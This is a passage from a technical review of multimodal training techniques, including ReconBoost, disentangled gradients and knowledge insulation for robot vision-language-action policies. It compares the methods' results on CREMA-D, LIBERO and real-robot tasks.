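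MLA also helped when the encoders were pretrained, but it mostly improved the weaker stream. On a collection of food photographs with text, it raised image-only accuracy from 63.1% to 72.2%, but accuracy with both inputs only from 93.1% to 93.5%.

ReconBoost makes each stream concentrate on what the others get wrong. While it updates one stream, the others stay fixed, and the loss rewards the stream both for matching the label and for differing from the others' combined prediction. For cross-entropy, the error signal on class $c$ works out as

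$$(1-\lambda)\,p_c+\lambda P_c-\mathbf{1}[c=y]$$

where $p_c$ is the stream's own probability, $P_c$ is the others' and $\lambda$ sets how much the others matter. Suppose an untrained stream gives the true class a probability of 0.1 and $\lambda$ is 0.5. If the others give that class 0.95, the error is −0.475. If they give it 0.05, the error is −0.925. With $\lambda=1$, the two errors would be −0.05 and −0.95, and starvation would return on every example the others already get right.

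ReconBoost only partly separates the streams, because after each turn it updates all of them from the joint loss for a while. On CREMA-D, Hua and colleagues report 79.8% accuracy, compared with 59.5% for plain joint training, 68.4% for an ensemble and 71.0% for teachers. Linear probes on the visual encoder gave 73.0%, while a visual model trained alone scored 50.1%. Removing competition can't by itself explain why the encoder beats one trained alone by 23 points. The focus on the other stream's errors may help, but the baseline also looks weak, since a visual model trained alone scored 68.2% in the experiments on disentangled gradients. In Kaffeza and colleagues' sentiment comparison, ReconBoost scored well below plain late fusion on MOSI with sound and video.

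### Which gradients to block

Disentangled gradient learning trains the encoders and the fusion layers at the same time, but from different losses. Each step has three parts:

1. Make the joint prediction with a stop-gradient on every encoder's features. The joint loss then updates only the fusion module and the classifier.
2. Make a prediction from each stream with the other streams' features set to zero. Send the gradient of this loss to that stream's encoder, multiplied by a constant $\alpha$.
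3. Delete the gradients that these single-stream losses leave in the fusion module and the classifier.

Because the single-stream losses pass through the same fusion module as the joint loss, the method needs no extra classifiers, but the encoders aren't fully independent. If the fusion module gives a stream's features small weights, the gradient that reaches that stream's encoder is small too.

| Training on CREMA-D | Audio only | Video only | Both |
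|---|---|---|---|
| Each stream alone | 62.2% | 68.2% | none |
| Plain joint training | 59.6% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
| Disentangled gradients | 63.1% | 69.1% | 77.5% |

On VGGSound, accuracy with both streams rose from 47.9% to 52.5%. On CREMA-D, accuracy was 73.3% when only the joint loss's gradients to the encoders were blocked, and 74.2% when only the single-stream gradients in the fusion layers were removed, so both changes contributed.

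Part of the gain may come from faster learning. Increasing $\alpha$ from 1 to 4 raised accuracy from 73.4% to 77.5%, and a larger $\alpha$ acts much like a higher learning rate for the encoders. A higher learning rate had also helped plain joint training in Wei and colleagues' experiments on the same dataset.

Disentangled gradients and unimodal teachers also help when a network labels every pixel of an indoor scene from colour and depth. When training started from random weights, the average overlap with the true regions was 38.6% for plain training, 40.5% with teachers and 41.7% with disentangled gradients. When the encoders were pretrained on ImageNet, the scores were 48.5%, 49.4% and 50.1%, so both methods gave smaller gains.

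### Features that matter only in combination

The drawback of training encoders separately is clearest on XOR. An encoder that sees only one of the two bits minimises its loss by predicting 50% every time, so training gives it no incentive to keep the bit. A fusion layer on top of the frozen encoders can solve the task only if their features happen to retain both bits.

Du and colleagues tested a similar case with pairs of random vectors, where the label depends on whether the two vectors point in similar or opposing directions. Models given only one vector scored 51.4% and 51.8%, while a joint network given both scored 92%. When they added a class that either vector alone could identify, the single-vector models scored about 70% and the joint network scored 94.4%.

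Disentangled gradients have the same limitation, because the encoders receive no gradient from a loss that depends on both streams. Training with teachers keeps the joint loss, but in a case like XOR it also pulls each encoder towards useless features. Du and colleagues' theorem that the network will learn paired features applies only to those predictive enough to outweigh this pull.

### Shielding a pretrained model from an untrained one

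In robot policies, the separation is usually between a pretrained vision-language model and the action expert, a new module that produces movements. The expert starts from random weights, and its early gradients can damage the pretrained model's language ability. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg et al., 2025) prevents this with a stop-gradient.

The action expert reads the pretrained model through attention. It compares its own queries $Q_a$ with the model's keys $K_b$ and takes a weighted average of the model's values $V_b$. Leaving out the expert's attention to its own tokens, knowledge insulation computes

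$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(Q_a\,\mathrm{sg}(K_b)^{\top}\right)\mathrm{sg}(V_b)$$

where sg is the stop-gradient. The expert can use everything the model computes but can't change it.

The pretrained model still has to adapt to robots, so a substitute loss trains it to predict the same movements as a sequence of discrete tokens. It also trains on ordinary captions and questions about pictures. A mask keeps the expert from copying the movement tokens. On the robot, the pretrained model still processes the images and the instruction, but the expert produces the movements because generating discrete tokens one by one is slow.

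Freezing the pretrained model led to 0% success because the model had never learned features suited to controlling a robot. When the task was to put requested objects in a drawer in an unfamiliar kitchen, policies trained without the stop-gradient followed instructions less well. When clearing a table, however, a policy trained without the stop-gradient also followed instructions well if its training included the captions and questions. Either the stop-gradient or the captions and questions can therefore protect the model's use of language. The captions and questions mattered most for objects absent from the robot data.

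π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps to reach similar performance on the table task, which easily outweighs the 20% of extra computation per step. The evidence for better final performance is weaker. The researchers ran ten trials per task for each policy, and on DROID, a set of real tabletop tasks, the scores of 0.55 for the insulated policy and 0.49 for π0 each had an uncertainty of 0.09. On LIBERO Goal, where the instruction is essential, the two were level, at 95.6% and 95.8%.

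Driess and colleagues acknowledge that their policy still sometimes ignores instructions, probably because of correlations in the training data. A stop-gradient can't remove those.

### Pretraining the action module

*APT* trains the action expert before introducing language instructions. In the first stage, the vision-language model stays frozen, and the expert learns to predict movements from images with every instruction masked. The second stage removes the mask, inserts a new layer after each of the expert's ten layers, and trains on the full data. A learned gate controls how much the vision-language model's features contribute to each layer.

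This deliberately trains the vision-only policy that other methods try to avoid. The reasoning is the same as for Xu and colleagues' two-stage method, but here the vision-only part keeps learning in the second stage, while in theirs it is frozen.

The policies had to pick up a named object among four and place it in a named container, in simulation.

| Policy | Familiar objects | New objects | New objects and surroundings |
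|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained expert, joint training | 88% | 56% | 34% |
| Untrained expert, stop-gradient | 90% | 58% | 40% |
| Pretrained expert, stop-gradient | 96% | 74% | 62% |
| Pretrained expert, joint training | 98% | 84% | 58% |
| π0.5 | 84% | 70% | 50% |

Pretraining the expert clearly mattered more than the stop-gradient. But these versions trained only on robot data, and those with a stop-gradient seem to have had no substitute loss to train the vision-language model, so they don't test Driess and colleagues' full method. The stop-gradient versions effectively froze the vision-language model, which worked here but not in Driess and colleagues' experiments. The tasks here were simpler, and *APT*'s expert processes the image and instruction tokens in its own layers, so it depends less on the frozen features.

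The benefit was smaller in an architecture like π0's, where the expert receives the vision-language model's features directly at every layer. *APT* suggests that this direct access disturbs what the expert learned in the first stage. Without large-scale pretraining data, the two-stage method still helped, but its benefit with new objects was much smaller.

On LIBERO-PRO, the version with joint fine-tuning averaged 27%, compared with 11% for π0.5. π0.5's near-zero scores on changed tasks may partly reflect the flaw in how that benchmark delivers instructions. π0.5 did better on the Goal suite with moved objects, scoring 38% against 10%. *APT* attributes this gap mostly to its own policy hitting obstacles on the way to the right object.

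The tests on a real robot avoid that flaw. After 30 demonstrations per task, *APT*'s policy placed familiar objects successfully in 29 of 30 trials, and π0.5 did so in 27. With new objects, containers and surroundings, *APT*'s policy succeeded in 28 of 40 trials and π0.5 in 16. The two policies also differ in their vision-language models, pretraining data and representation of movements, so pretraining the action expert may not account for the whole difference.
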